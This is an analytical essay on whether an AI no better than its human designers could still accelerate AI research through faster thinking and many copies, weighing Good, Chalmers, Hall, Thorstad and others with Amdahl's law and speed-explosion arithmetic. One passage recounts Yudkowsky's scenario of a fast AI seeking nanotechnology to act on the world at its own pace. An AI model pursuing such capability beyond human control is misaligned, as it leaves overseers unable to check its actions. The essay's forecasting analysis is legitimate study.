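# Recursive self-improvement by a mind no better than its human designers: what speed and copies could change

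## The argument for runaway improvement and the objection that it would stall

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce better ones still. Writers on the future of AI have long suspected that this process could run away, with each generation of machines arriving sooner than the last or improving on it by more, until machine abilities far exceeded human ones. Others doubt this, partly because it is not obvious why an AI would speed anything up at the start of the process, when it is only about as good at designing AI as the people who built it. Whether it would depends on how good its ideas are, how fast it thinks and how many copies of it are at work. Using the single word "intelligence" for all three causes a good deal of confusion.

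### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the standard argument for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

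In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers fills in a step that Good passes over quickly. He argues that a machine that is better than people at designing machines can design something better than the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

Chalmers also states the step formally. Let G(x) measure some ability of a system x, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x could create. Suppose people build a machine whose G is δ times their own. If G′ rises at least in proportion to G, the machine can build a successor with at least δ times its own ability, and so on. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. If δ = 1, the machine only equals its makers, and the same reasoning guarantees only that each generation can build a successor at least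 as able as itself. Good's argument starts from a machine already better than any human designer, so it doesn't cover what a machine only as good as its designers would do.

### The stall argument

The stall argument supplies a pessimistic answer: an AI no better than humans at design would improve AI no faster than humans do, so that no runaway follows. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The AI designs AI systems as well as human researchers do, and no better.
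2. Human researchers needed decades, and thousands of people, for the advances that produced this AI.
3. So the AI adds one more worker to a field of thousands.
4. One more worker in a field of thousands makes almost no difference to its pace.
5. Therefore AI goes on improving at about the human pace, and there is no runaway.

Respectable evidence supports premise 2. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites economists who studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the doublings only by using far more labor and capital. The weak point is the move from 1 to 3. Premise 1 is about how good a mind's ideas and judgments are when time and number of workers are held equal. Step 3 is about the amount of work, and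 it follows only if the AI also thinks at human speed and exists in a single copy, which neither premise establishes.

An older and more sweeping form of the objection holds that the very idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a mistake. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines this view, which had a strong following among AI and cognitive science researchers, who called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Their main evidence was a long record of failure. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference already listed self-improvement as a topic for study, but the attempts that followed kept stalling. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, while programs with a wider scope "learned" only when somebody programmed them. The two that came closest, Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well for a while and then stopped making progress.

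Hall adds two broader arguments. The first is that chimpanzees learn but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work at it, and humans may have a ceiling of their own. The second is that any learner needs some built-in bias toward certain conclusions. A strong bias lets it learn quickly but only within a narrow range, while a weak one makes learning too slow to be useful.

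Hall nevertheless rejects the dictum because, although he grants that single minds get stuck, the scientific community does not seem to. Its members have different biases, some maverick eventually finds the one that fits, and no upper bound on what science can learn is in sight. If we can build one machine of human level, he argues, we can build a machine that emulates a community of such minds. But this reply requires many machines at the level of research scientists before the feedback can begin. Hall therefore expects any takeoff to come more slowly than others had imagined.

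The historical evidence is now out of date. Hall described automatic programming as one of AI's most poorly developed subfields and predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers. Nineteen years later, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the feats of current systems the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. The bootstrap fallacy can therefore no longer rest on the claim that machines can't write programs, though translating code is far from unlimited self-improvement. Hall's positive argument also has a gap, because a community that keeps learning about the world may not be able to build better minds.

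Hall also distinguishes creating an equal mind from creating a better one, a distinction the stall argument tends to overlook. If people can eventually create an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind could create another at the same level. This doesn't settle whether either could create a better one. "Stall" may therefore mean that a human-level mind can never design a better one, or that it can do so only in the time people would take. If the first claim is true, extra speed would only produce equal minds faster. Extra speed and extra copies are the relevant reply to the second claim.

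### Whether a human-quality mind can design a better one

Chalmers calls the claim about ability "failure of takeoff". His main argument against it concerns extendible methods of making AI, which are methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, then improving the method will soon produce AI above the human level. As Chalmers says, two of the argument's three premises are true by definition, so the argument depends on the third, that the method that first produces human-level AI will be extendible.

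Ordinary reproduction, which is how we make human-level minds at present, is not an obvious example, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain on a computer, fits less well, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. It is also the clearest instance of a mind no better than its designers. Chalmers adds that emulated brains on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might find another route to greater-than-human AI much sooner than people could without them, which bears directly on the argument that improvement would stall.

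Improvement could stall if human beings sit at a peak in the space of possible minds, or if our ability to create intelligence runs out at our own level. Chalmers thinks neither is very plausible, though he does not claim to refute them. The second would be quite a coincidence. Genewein and colleagues describe a more recent and specific worry, the still hypothetical "abstraction barrier". Present systems learn mostly from human concepts and may be unable to form really new ones. A model trained on as much text as today's, all from before Newton, would hardly have reasoned its way to general relativity. If the barrier exists, a single AI might remain at about the human level, though they add that a large collective of such AIs might still go well beyond it.

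For improvement to run away, rather than stop one step above the human level, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that any gain in a system's intelligence brings at least as large a proportional gain in its ability to design further minds. He describes how this could fail: a 10% gain in intelligence might bring only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that keep halving in this way compound to a total of about 21%, and improvement stalls there. Chalmers nonetheless expects gains to hold up or grow. He suggests that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, but that this made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

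Thorstad thinks this example is inadequate. It is one observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries still lay ahead. Proportionality may have held then, but the argument needs it to continue through many rounds of improvement. Extrapolation of this kind can fail, as when a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to accelerating growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it is unclear why we should call the gap in design ability small when its results were so large.

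These seem to be good objections to a long series of improvements. They support the stall argument much less, because Thorstad is arguing against the prospect of an AI orders of magnitude beyond us, and he allows that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" past present knowledge. Designing a mind somewhat better than a human one could well be research of that kind. Chalmers says that even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. He treats intelligence and speed as independent, so speed alone never counts as intelligence.

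### Whether it could do so only at the human pace

On the claim about pace, the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a useful division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad states it:

Rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one more unit from its current level. The stall argument rests on the assumption that optimization power is fixed if the quality of the effort is fixed, but optimization power also depends on the amount of effort.

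Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that this third form must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

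This report uses the words in a more modest sense that applies to any mind. Speed is how much step-by-step thinking one mind does in a given amount of calendar time. Number means copies, or instances of the same AI system working at the same time. Quality keeps the meaning given above. Subjective time measures the thinking a mind does, so a mind at 50 times human speed has 50 subjective years in one calendar year. The borders between these terms are not perfectly sharp. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a comment on the book, points out that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation very slowly, and asks whether superior quality is then just a great deal of speed. In practice, a human life is too short for most of those computations, so the distinction remains useful.

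In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, adding one AI of the same quality and speed raises total effort by 0.1%, consistent with the stall argument. If the AI thinks 50 times as fast, effort rises by 5%. If 2,000 copies run at that speed, they do the work of 100,000 people, and total effort is 101 times what it was. Even if resistance meanwhile grows eighteenfold, as it did over four decades of chip research, progress is still between five and six times as fast as before, even though the AIs are no better than human researchers.

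The estimate is too high because it assumes that twice as many researchers working at once do twice as much. They usually do less because they duplicate one another's work or wait for a colleague's result. Economists account for this with a parallelization penalty. A faster mind partly avoids this penalty because it can speed up steps that must be done in order and so can't be divided among many researchers.

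The AI field took decades to assemble its thousands of people. Genewein and colleagues observe that an organization with enough computers might multiply its artificial researchers by about 20 within hours, by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks, by installing new machines. At the rate they estimate computing resources are growing, an organization could run 18 times as many for the same cost after a little over a year, or somewhat longer if growth from increased spending is excluded. They conclude that even AIs "no better than humans at AI research" could plausibly speed it up until some other friction intervenes.

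This answers the first half of step 5 in the stall argument but not the second. Research that becomes five times as fast may stay at that pace, or slow down again as problems get harder. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs, requires more than a big workforce. Whether it occurs depends largely on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. So someone can consistently reject the claim that human-quality AI would add only one worker and still expect no runaway.

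### What "human-level" means

The stall argument also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The range between these two levels is very wide, and "no better than its human designers" could refer to almost any point in it.

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human cannot do AI research, so an AI that matched that person in every respect would add less than one worker to the field, and running it faster might not help. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, but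 concedes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. A real system, however, is unlikely to be average at everything. Because present models already exceed people in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, possibly including programming.

If the AI instead equals the best researcher alive, a thousand copies of it would have a higher average ability than any human field has had, because few people in a field are that good. This would be true even though no copy surpassed the best human. Genewein and colleagues would already place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks between AGI and superintelligence.

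They define artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that reliably outdoes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A machine just short of this, which only matched such a research field at the field's own pace, would in one sense still be no better than its human designers taken together. But switching it on would double the research effort, so step 3 of the stall argument, which assumes the machine adds only one worker, would be false.

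### Ideas, code, experiments and compute

Even a huge and fast workforce does not speed up every part of AI research equally. Researchers come up with ideas, write code to test them, and run experiments, which often means training a model and waiting for the result. Experiments also need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. More thinking per calendar day helps most with ideas and code, but it does not make an experiment run faster. Genewein and colleagues stress that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish.

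Thorstad gives the arithmetic of such a bottleneck for algorithms. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose a research project spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking and coding and the rest on experiments. A workforce that thinks and codes at 50 times human speed would finish the project about 8.5 times as fast. If experiments take up half the time, it would finish a little under twice as fast.

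A mind can get around part of this by choosing its experiments well. The skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste, and it is the part of quality that people in the field discuss most. An AI with human-level taste would waste as many experiments as people do if it gave them the same amount of thought. But a fast AI would have weeks of subjective time to consider each experiment while the previous one ran, and it is an open question how far that extra thought can substitute for better judgment.

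Compute sets a further limit, because chips used to run artificial researchers are not available for experiments. Genewein and colleagues break the recent growth of AI's resources into three yearly factors: about 1.5 from better hardware per dollar, 2.5 from higher spending, and 3 from algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The product is roughly 11, which they round down to 10. Artificial researchers who only think, write code and run experiments on existing machines act most directly on the factor of 3. Their effect on the other two is less direct, since better chips also require factories and higher spending requires somebody willing to pay.

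## A human mind running a million times faster

It is easier to imagine a mind running faster than to imagine a better one, since its ideas and judgments can stay the same. Several well-known writers have imagined a sped-up mind no better than a person's to argue that even an AI of human quality would transform research. They assume speeds from ten to a million times human speed, and some of them also change things other than speed.

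### The examples

Hall predicted in 2007 that, ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software running on machinery of the same cost would do human tasks 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes, homework included, and write a well-researched book in two or three hours. It would produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. That last figure is about right because two weeks at 1,000 times human speed is 38 subjective years, roughly a career. He also claimed that it could read an average book in one second with full comprehension, which is too optimistic because one second at that speed is less than 17 subjective minutes.

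Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as ours, without exotic methods such as quantum computing. A human mind running at that speed would experience a subjective year about every 31 seconds and a subjective millennium in under nine hours.

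The most quoted version of this idea is Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Milan (2024) quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Its simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also describes a friend dropping a teacup, which at 10,000 times takes several hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the mind to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one meter in about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. A mind this fast would find everything else in the physical world slow too. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thought it might partly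 cope by being very tiny, or by being virtual.

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) presented the idea in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk with over six million views on the TED site. Harris imagined a machine that was no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT and whose only advantage was speed. He argued that because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. By his estimate, it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,000 years. Since the machine matches a whole team, these are years of teamwork, so if the team has ten members, the machine's week equals about 190,000 person-years.

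Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, changes speed, number of copies and intelligence all at once in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do 10 million subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, ten times as much as a single mind running a million times faster than a person. But each copy would get at most 100 years of continuous thought in that year. Amodei also assumes geniuses, so his example doesn't show what a mind of ordinary quality would do.

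### Where the million comes from

The figure of a million comes from comparing how often transistors switch with how often neurons fire. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures as ten million times faster for the components and about two million times faster for the signals between them. Harris goes from component speed to the speed of thought in one sentence, but this requires an assumption about how many machine steps must run in sequence to do the work of a brain.

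*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explicitly assumes that the work of a single neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement presents this as a point about what is physically possible with 2025 hardware, and notes that scientists don't agree on how many transistors are needed to simulate a neuron "choosing whether to fire". A forum post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, also assumes about a thousand machine steps, but for a whole thought instead of one spike, and so arrives at a speedup of a million, a hundred times larger.

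Hardware on this scale would also be expensive. In a discussion titled *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one commenter estimated that running the language model GPT-3.5 one to two million times faster than a brain would take about 310,000 times the silicon of one H100, a leading AI chip of the time, with a separate circuit for each weight (a number the model learned in training). The commenter put this at over 2,400 times the hardware rumored to run a single copy of GPT-4. Building such a machine would mean giving up thousands of slower copies to get one very fast one.

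Hall's 1,000 has a different weakness. He based it on Moore's law, assuming that computing per dollar would double every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, which gives a factor of about 58 over ten years. Cheaper computing also doesn't necessarily mean faster thinking. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay comparing emulated minds with a time machine from a cartoon, notes that processor clock speeds stagnated and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead. Heat is the main obstacle to higher speeds, and even powerful cooling might only take a standard chip from 2–4 GHz to a little over 5. This kind of progress favors running more copies of a mind over running each copy faster.

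The millionfold speedup is therefore best read as a claim about what physics allows. It is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because the most serious objection applies at any speed.

### Thinking is only part of the work

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made that objection in a 2008 essay called *Thinkism*, his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His examples are curing cancer and prolonging life. He argues that no mind, however intelligent, can work out how the human body functions just by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, and a cell's metabolism doesn't speed up because the observer thinks faster. Kelly accepts that an AI could accelerate science, partly through fast simulations. But people would have to check the simulations against real cells, which takes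 calendar time.

Amodei accepts a good deal of this, even though his imagined AIs are much better than human. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Amodei's proposal that we ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. Amodei's essay lists five such limits:

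- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and chemical reactions take the time they take, and so do building hardware and talking to people.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, and wait for accelerators to tell them which are true.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
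- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is about a tenfold speedup, from minds he assumes are brilliant and 10 to 100 times as fast as ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper that predicts very rapid change, describes AI compressing decades of development "into years or months". Even that is far less than a million-fold acceleration.

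Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to describe computers with many processors, explains why the two numbers can be so far apart. Let p be the share of a job's original duration that can be sped up, and let s be the factor by which it speeds up. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time the slow part takes. As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and the whole expression approaches 1/(1 − p). If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, p is 0.9 and the limit is the tenfold gain in Thorstad's example.

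| Share that speeds up (p) | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

With p at 90%, going from 1,000 times human speed to a million speeds up the project by about 1%. Harris's week then produces what a human team would have done in ten weeks, instead of 20,000 years. If only 1% of the work can't be accelerated, the week produces a little under two years of work. To finish even half a million times faster, a project that takes a person a 2,000-hour working year could include no more than about seven seconds of unavoidable waiting.

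The law has a weakness of its own, which is that it holds the recipe for the work constant. Jones's model of research relaxes this. It divides research into tasks, some for machines and some for people, and lets a laboratory move its budget between them. A parameter θ, always below zero, sets how badly a shortage of one task holds up the rest, and the more negative it is, the worse the bottleneck. Suppose machines start out just as cost-effective as people at a share γ of the tasks, and then become unboundedly good at them. It follows from Jones's formula that the rate of progress rises by a factor of

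(1/(1 − γ))^(1 − 1/θ)

With nine-tenths of the tasks automated and the most severe bottlenecks possible, this is 10, the same as Amdahl's limit. With θ at −1, it is 100, because the money saved on automated tasks pays for ten times as many people on the remaining tenth, and the abundant output of the automated tasks partly makes up for the work that is still scarce. So a tenfold ceiling isn't inevitable. But the calculation assumes that ten times the money gets ten times as much of the slow work done, which is plausible if the work needs more technicians but not if it requires waiting for a cell to divide.

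Jones also finds that returns to better machines diminish. In his model, a 1% gain in the machines' productivity raises the rate of progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. In the example with θ at −1, that share falls from 90% to about 8% by the time machines are 10,000 times as cost-effective as people.

Yudkowsky also recognized the problem of the slow outside world, and he argued that a fast mind would work on it directly. In his chapter, an AI first seeks "rapid infrastructure", meaning some way of acting on the physical world at high speed. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds things from individual atoms. He imagines the AI obtaining it within a week, a very long time for the AI, after which events proceed on the AI's timescale instead of ours. In terms of Amdahl's law, the AI is raising p, so it is fair to criticize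 anyone who treats p as a constant. But the AI would still spend most of that first week waiting for people and laboratories, and everything afterward depends on a technology that nobody has built.

### How much a mind can infer from little data

Kelly's argument also depends on science being limited more by data than by thought. Yudkowsky disputes this in his 2008 parable *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, which turns out to be a message from outside the universe. More of it arrives at long intervals, so people have ample time to study each installment, and they infer the physics of the senders' world from very few pictures. Eventually they realize that they live in a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than they do and have no idea how much their message has revealed.

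Yudkowsky concludes that we greatly underestimate how much a small amount of evidence can reveal. He claims that a superintelligence that weighed evidence perfectly, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Einstein worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915, and most of what he needed was already in print, including an unexplained drift in the orbit of Mercury. For a mind of the same quality running a million times faster, those eight years would pass in about four minutes. Presumably other discoveries could be made from existing literature, but nobody has had time to make them. Jones describes a "burden of knowledge" under which each researcher can master only a shrinking share of what humanity knows, so connections between distant fields go unnoticed. At a million times human speed, a mind that spent five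 subjective hours on each book could read more than 30 million books in a week.

But thought can't extract from data what the data don't contain. Information theory has an exact version of this. Let X be the fact one wants to know, Y the available data, and Z any conclusion one computes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. More thinking can bring Z up toward the limit but never past it. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that theory sets a maximum to how efficiently any intelligent system, however advanced, can learn from data. Kelly and Yudkowsky could both accept the inequality, and their real disagreement is over how far below the limit present science lies. The answer surely varies by field. Theoretical physics in 1907 was well below it. For the aging of cells, many of the relevant measurements may not exist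 yet.

*That Alien Message* is also weaker evidence about speed than it seems, because neither of its examples is a human-quality mind with a lot of time. Its people are a whole civilization, well above our average in quality, and the observer of the apple is an ideal reasoner. Even that observer only considers general relativity as a hypothesis, which is far from knowing it to be true. Yudkowsky grants that Newton's theory might still look more likely after three frames, and only better measurements could make general relativity the more likely of the two.

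### Research that happens inside computers

Another reply to Kelly is that AI research, unlike biology, studies programs, which an AI can write, run and inspect without waiting for a cell to grow or a regulator to approve a trial. If p is close to 1 anywhere, it should be in work like this.

Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof requires no laboratory and a computer can check it. Genewein and colleagues count among the feats of recent systems hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in a single batch, many in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. Kelly's objection has little force here because most of the work is thinking, although people still have to decide which results matter.

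AI research gains less from this speed, because its experiments take just as long however fast the researcher thinks. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a one-minute test takes nearly two subjective years, an hour-long experiment takes 114 years, and a three-month training run takes 250,000. Genewein and colleagues and the time chamber essay both observe that the mind can pause or turn to other work instead of waiting, but this doesn't bring the result any sooner. Amodei likewise notes that the software his fast AIs interact with may hold them up. The shortage of compute is a separate limit.

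However, the share of AI research spent waiting depends on how people do the research. Human researchers often run an experiment because it is quicker than thinking for another month. For a fast mind, another month of thought takes almost no time. Suppose a project spends a tenth of its time on 100 equally long experiments, and longer thought beforehand would make 80 of them unnecessary. The part that can't be accelerated falls from a tenth to a fiftieth of the original duration, and the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 10 times to 50 times. It is unclear how many experiments a mind of unchanged quality could eliminate this way. The million-fold examples don't help answer this, because they give only the number of years of thought, not what the thought is about.

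Kelly's objection is therefore weaker for AI research, which happens inside computers, but it still applies. A speedup of ten or a few tens of times seems easier to defend than one of thousands. But even at ten times the present pace, a decade of AI progress would take a year, whereas the stall argument predicts progress at the ordinary human pace.

### Whether one mind would stay productive

All these calculations assume that the ten-thousandth subjective year is as useful as the first. No human example supports this, because nobody has had much more than a century of adult life. Harris's 19,000 years would be about 480 consecutive 40-year careers for the same team.

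Hall worries that a single individual, even one freed from the usual limits on learning and lifespan, might become so set in his ways that he gets stuck in "some local maximum of knowledge", where any small change of mind makes things worse even though a better position exists further off. In a scientific community, mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can push the others out of such a position. Hall also notes that people are slow to get things into long-term memory, which can probably hold only so much. A faithful emulation of a human brain would presumably have both limits, so it might read 30 million books and retain only a few thousand.

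In favor of the long-lived mind, he mentions that many of us feel no definite limit to what we could learn with enough time and attention. He admits that we may be unaware of our limits, and that plenty of people do reach one in mathematics or economics. *Superintelligence 5* offers a more practical defense, granting that groups owe some of their success to varied knowledge and approaches but arguing that one fast mind could adopt different approaches at different times. However, people often change approach because a colleague or an experiment forces them to, and a mind alone for centuries would have neither.

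The time chamber essay illustrates this isolation with a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*, where two people can spend a year for each day that passes outside. Researchers in such a room could not order a missing part or ask an expert, and nobody outside could tell them that their plan was crazy. The essay judges that academics who shut themselves away for a millennium would very probably be a "sheer waste of human capital". It argues that an emulated mind is much better off because it can communicate with the outside world, switch tasks or slow down to real time, draw on the world's power plants and chip factories, and escape aging. The essay suggests that people who doubt that speed gives much advantage are picturing the sealed room instead.

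At 365 times human speed that seems right. A web page that loads in one second takes about six subjective minutes, which is irritating but tolerable. At a million times human speed it takes eleven and a half days, and a colleague who replies after an hour has taken over a century. A mind running that fast is practically back in the sealed room, unless it has other fast minds to talk to or slows down so much that it loses most of its advantage. Harris's imaginary machine is equivalent to a team, which helps here, though members of a team can also persuade each other of the same mistake.

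The harm from going stale depends on how it happens. Suppose a mind's useful output halves with every subjective century. Then 19,000 years of thought would produce only as much as about 144 years of fresh thought, less than 1% of what the mind would have produced had it stayed fresh. That is still far more research in a week than Amdahl's law allows if even one part in a thousand of the work has to wait for the outside world. Waiting would therefore limit the mind long before it ran out of useful thoughts. A mind that gets stuck on a wrong approach to the one problem that matters is worse off, since it may get nothing from the remaining millennia.

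## AI designers who run on the chips they design

Harris and Bostrom assume that their imaginary minds are fast. The argument Chalmers calls the "speed explosion" is about how a mind might become fast. Suppose that AIs of human quality design the computer chips they run on. Each new chip makes them think faster, so they finish the next one sooner. If the argument works, progress can keep accelerating even if the quality of their thinking never improves, and the stall argument fails.

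### From more researchers to faster ones

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. But Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled a growing number of researchers and left their speed alone. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff chose A (about 0.173) so that the human community alone would double x every four years. In the first equation, each dollar spent adds more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers.

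For any R above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025 a set of 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent on them, R would be 0.1 and c would reach infinity in about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every 1.7 years instead of every four, as in Solomonoff's model. At that rate, c would reach infinity in about six years. His model leaves out factories and any tendency for problems to get harder.

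The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, an email to a futurist mailing list, that nobody needs to get smarter. He argued that computing power doubles every two years, so once the researchers are themselves computers, it will double every two subjective years and reach infinity four years later. Hanson (1996) answered the next day that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the step from calendar years to subjective ones.

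In Chalmers's 2010 version, each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent. The process still reaches its limit after four years, because only the doubling in speed shortens each generation. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the fastest that physics allows. He also notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 essay on the subject is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

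Yudkowsky nevertheless returned to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), mainly to explain real feedback. Intel's chip engineers already used computers, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years in the future would only cut the doubling time of their hardware from eighteen months to about seventeen. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make them 64 times as fast. He called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and to make it work he had to assume that the engineers' robots and sensors sped up too and that their customers and investors lived on the same chips.

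### Why the limit is four years

Measure speed in multiples of human speed, starting at 1. If a doubling takes two subjective years, designers at speed s need 2/s calendar years for it. The doublings therefore take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2/(1 − 1/2) = 4

The first n doublings of speed take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years in total, which approaches four years as n grows. The first three take three and a half years and bring the designers to eight times human speed. Infinitely many more fit into the remaining six months. If speed rises smoothly during each generation instead of jumping at the end, the limit is about 2.9 years.

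Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of this kind in a finite system usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it reaches infinity. Here it would have to slow because the designers would have only two minutes for the twentieth doubling, in which to finish a chip, manufacture it and move onto it.

### Waiting for the factory

Suppose that manufacturing each generation of chips takes half a year, however fast the designers think. The doublings now take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and the intervals keep shrinking toward half a year. Speed no longer becomes infinite at a finite date, because n doublings always take more than n/2 years.

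Ten doublings still take only about nine years, compared with 25 for human designers using the same factories. The eventual pace is five times the human one, the limit under Amdahl's law when nobody can speed up half a year of a 2.5-year job.

A real delay could be longer. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* separates designing better chips from producing more of them, and gives production the longest expected time lags because it involves building new factories. The argument also assumes that the original two years were spent entirely on thinking. If people spent six months of each generation on design and eighteen on building and testing, even infinitely fast designers would get a doubling only every eighteen months.

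Yudkowsky's fast robots are meant to remove this obstacle. If the half-year of manufacturing got a tenth shorter with each generation, the delays would total five years, and there would again be a limit date, nine years after the start. But the delay would have to keep shrinking until a factory could produce a new generation of chips in seconds.

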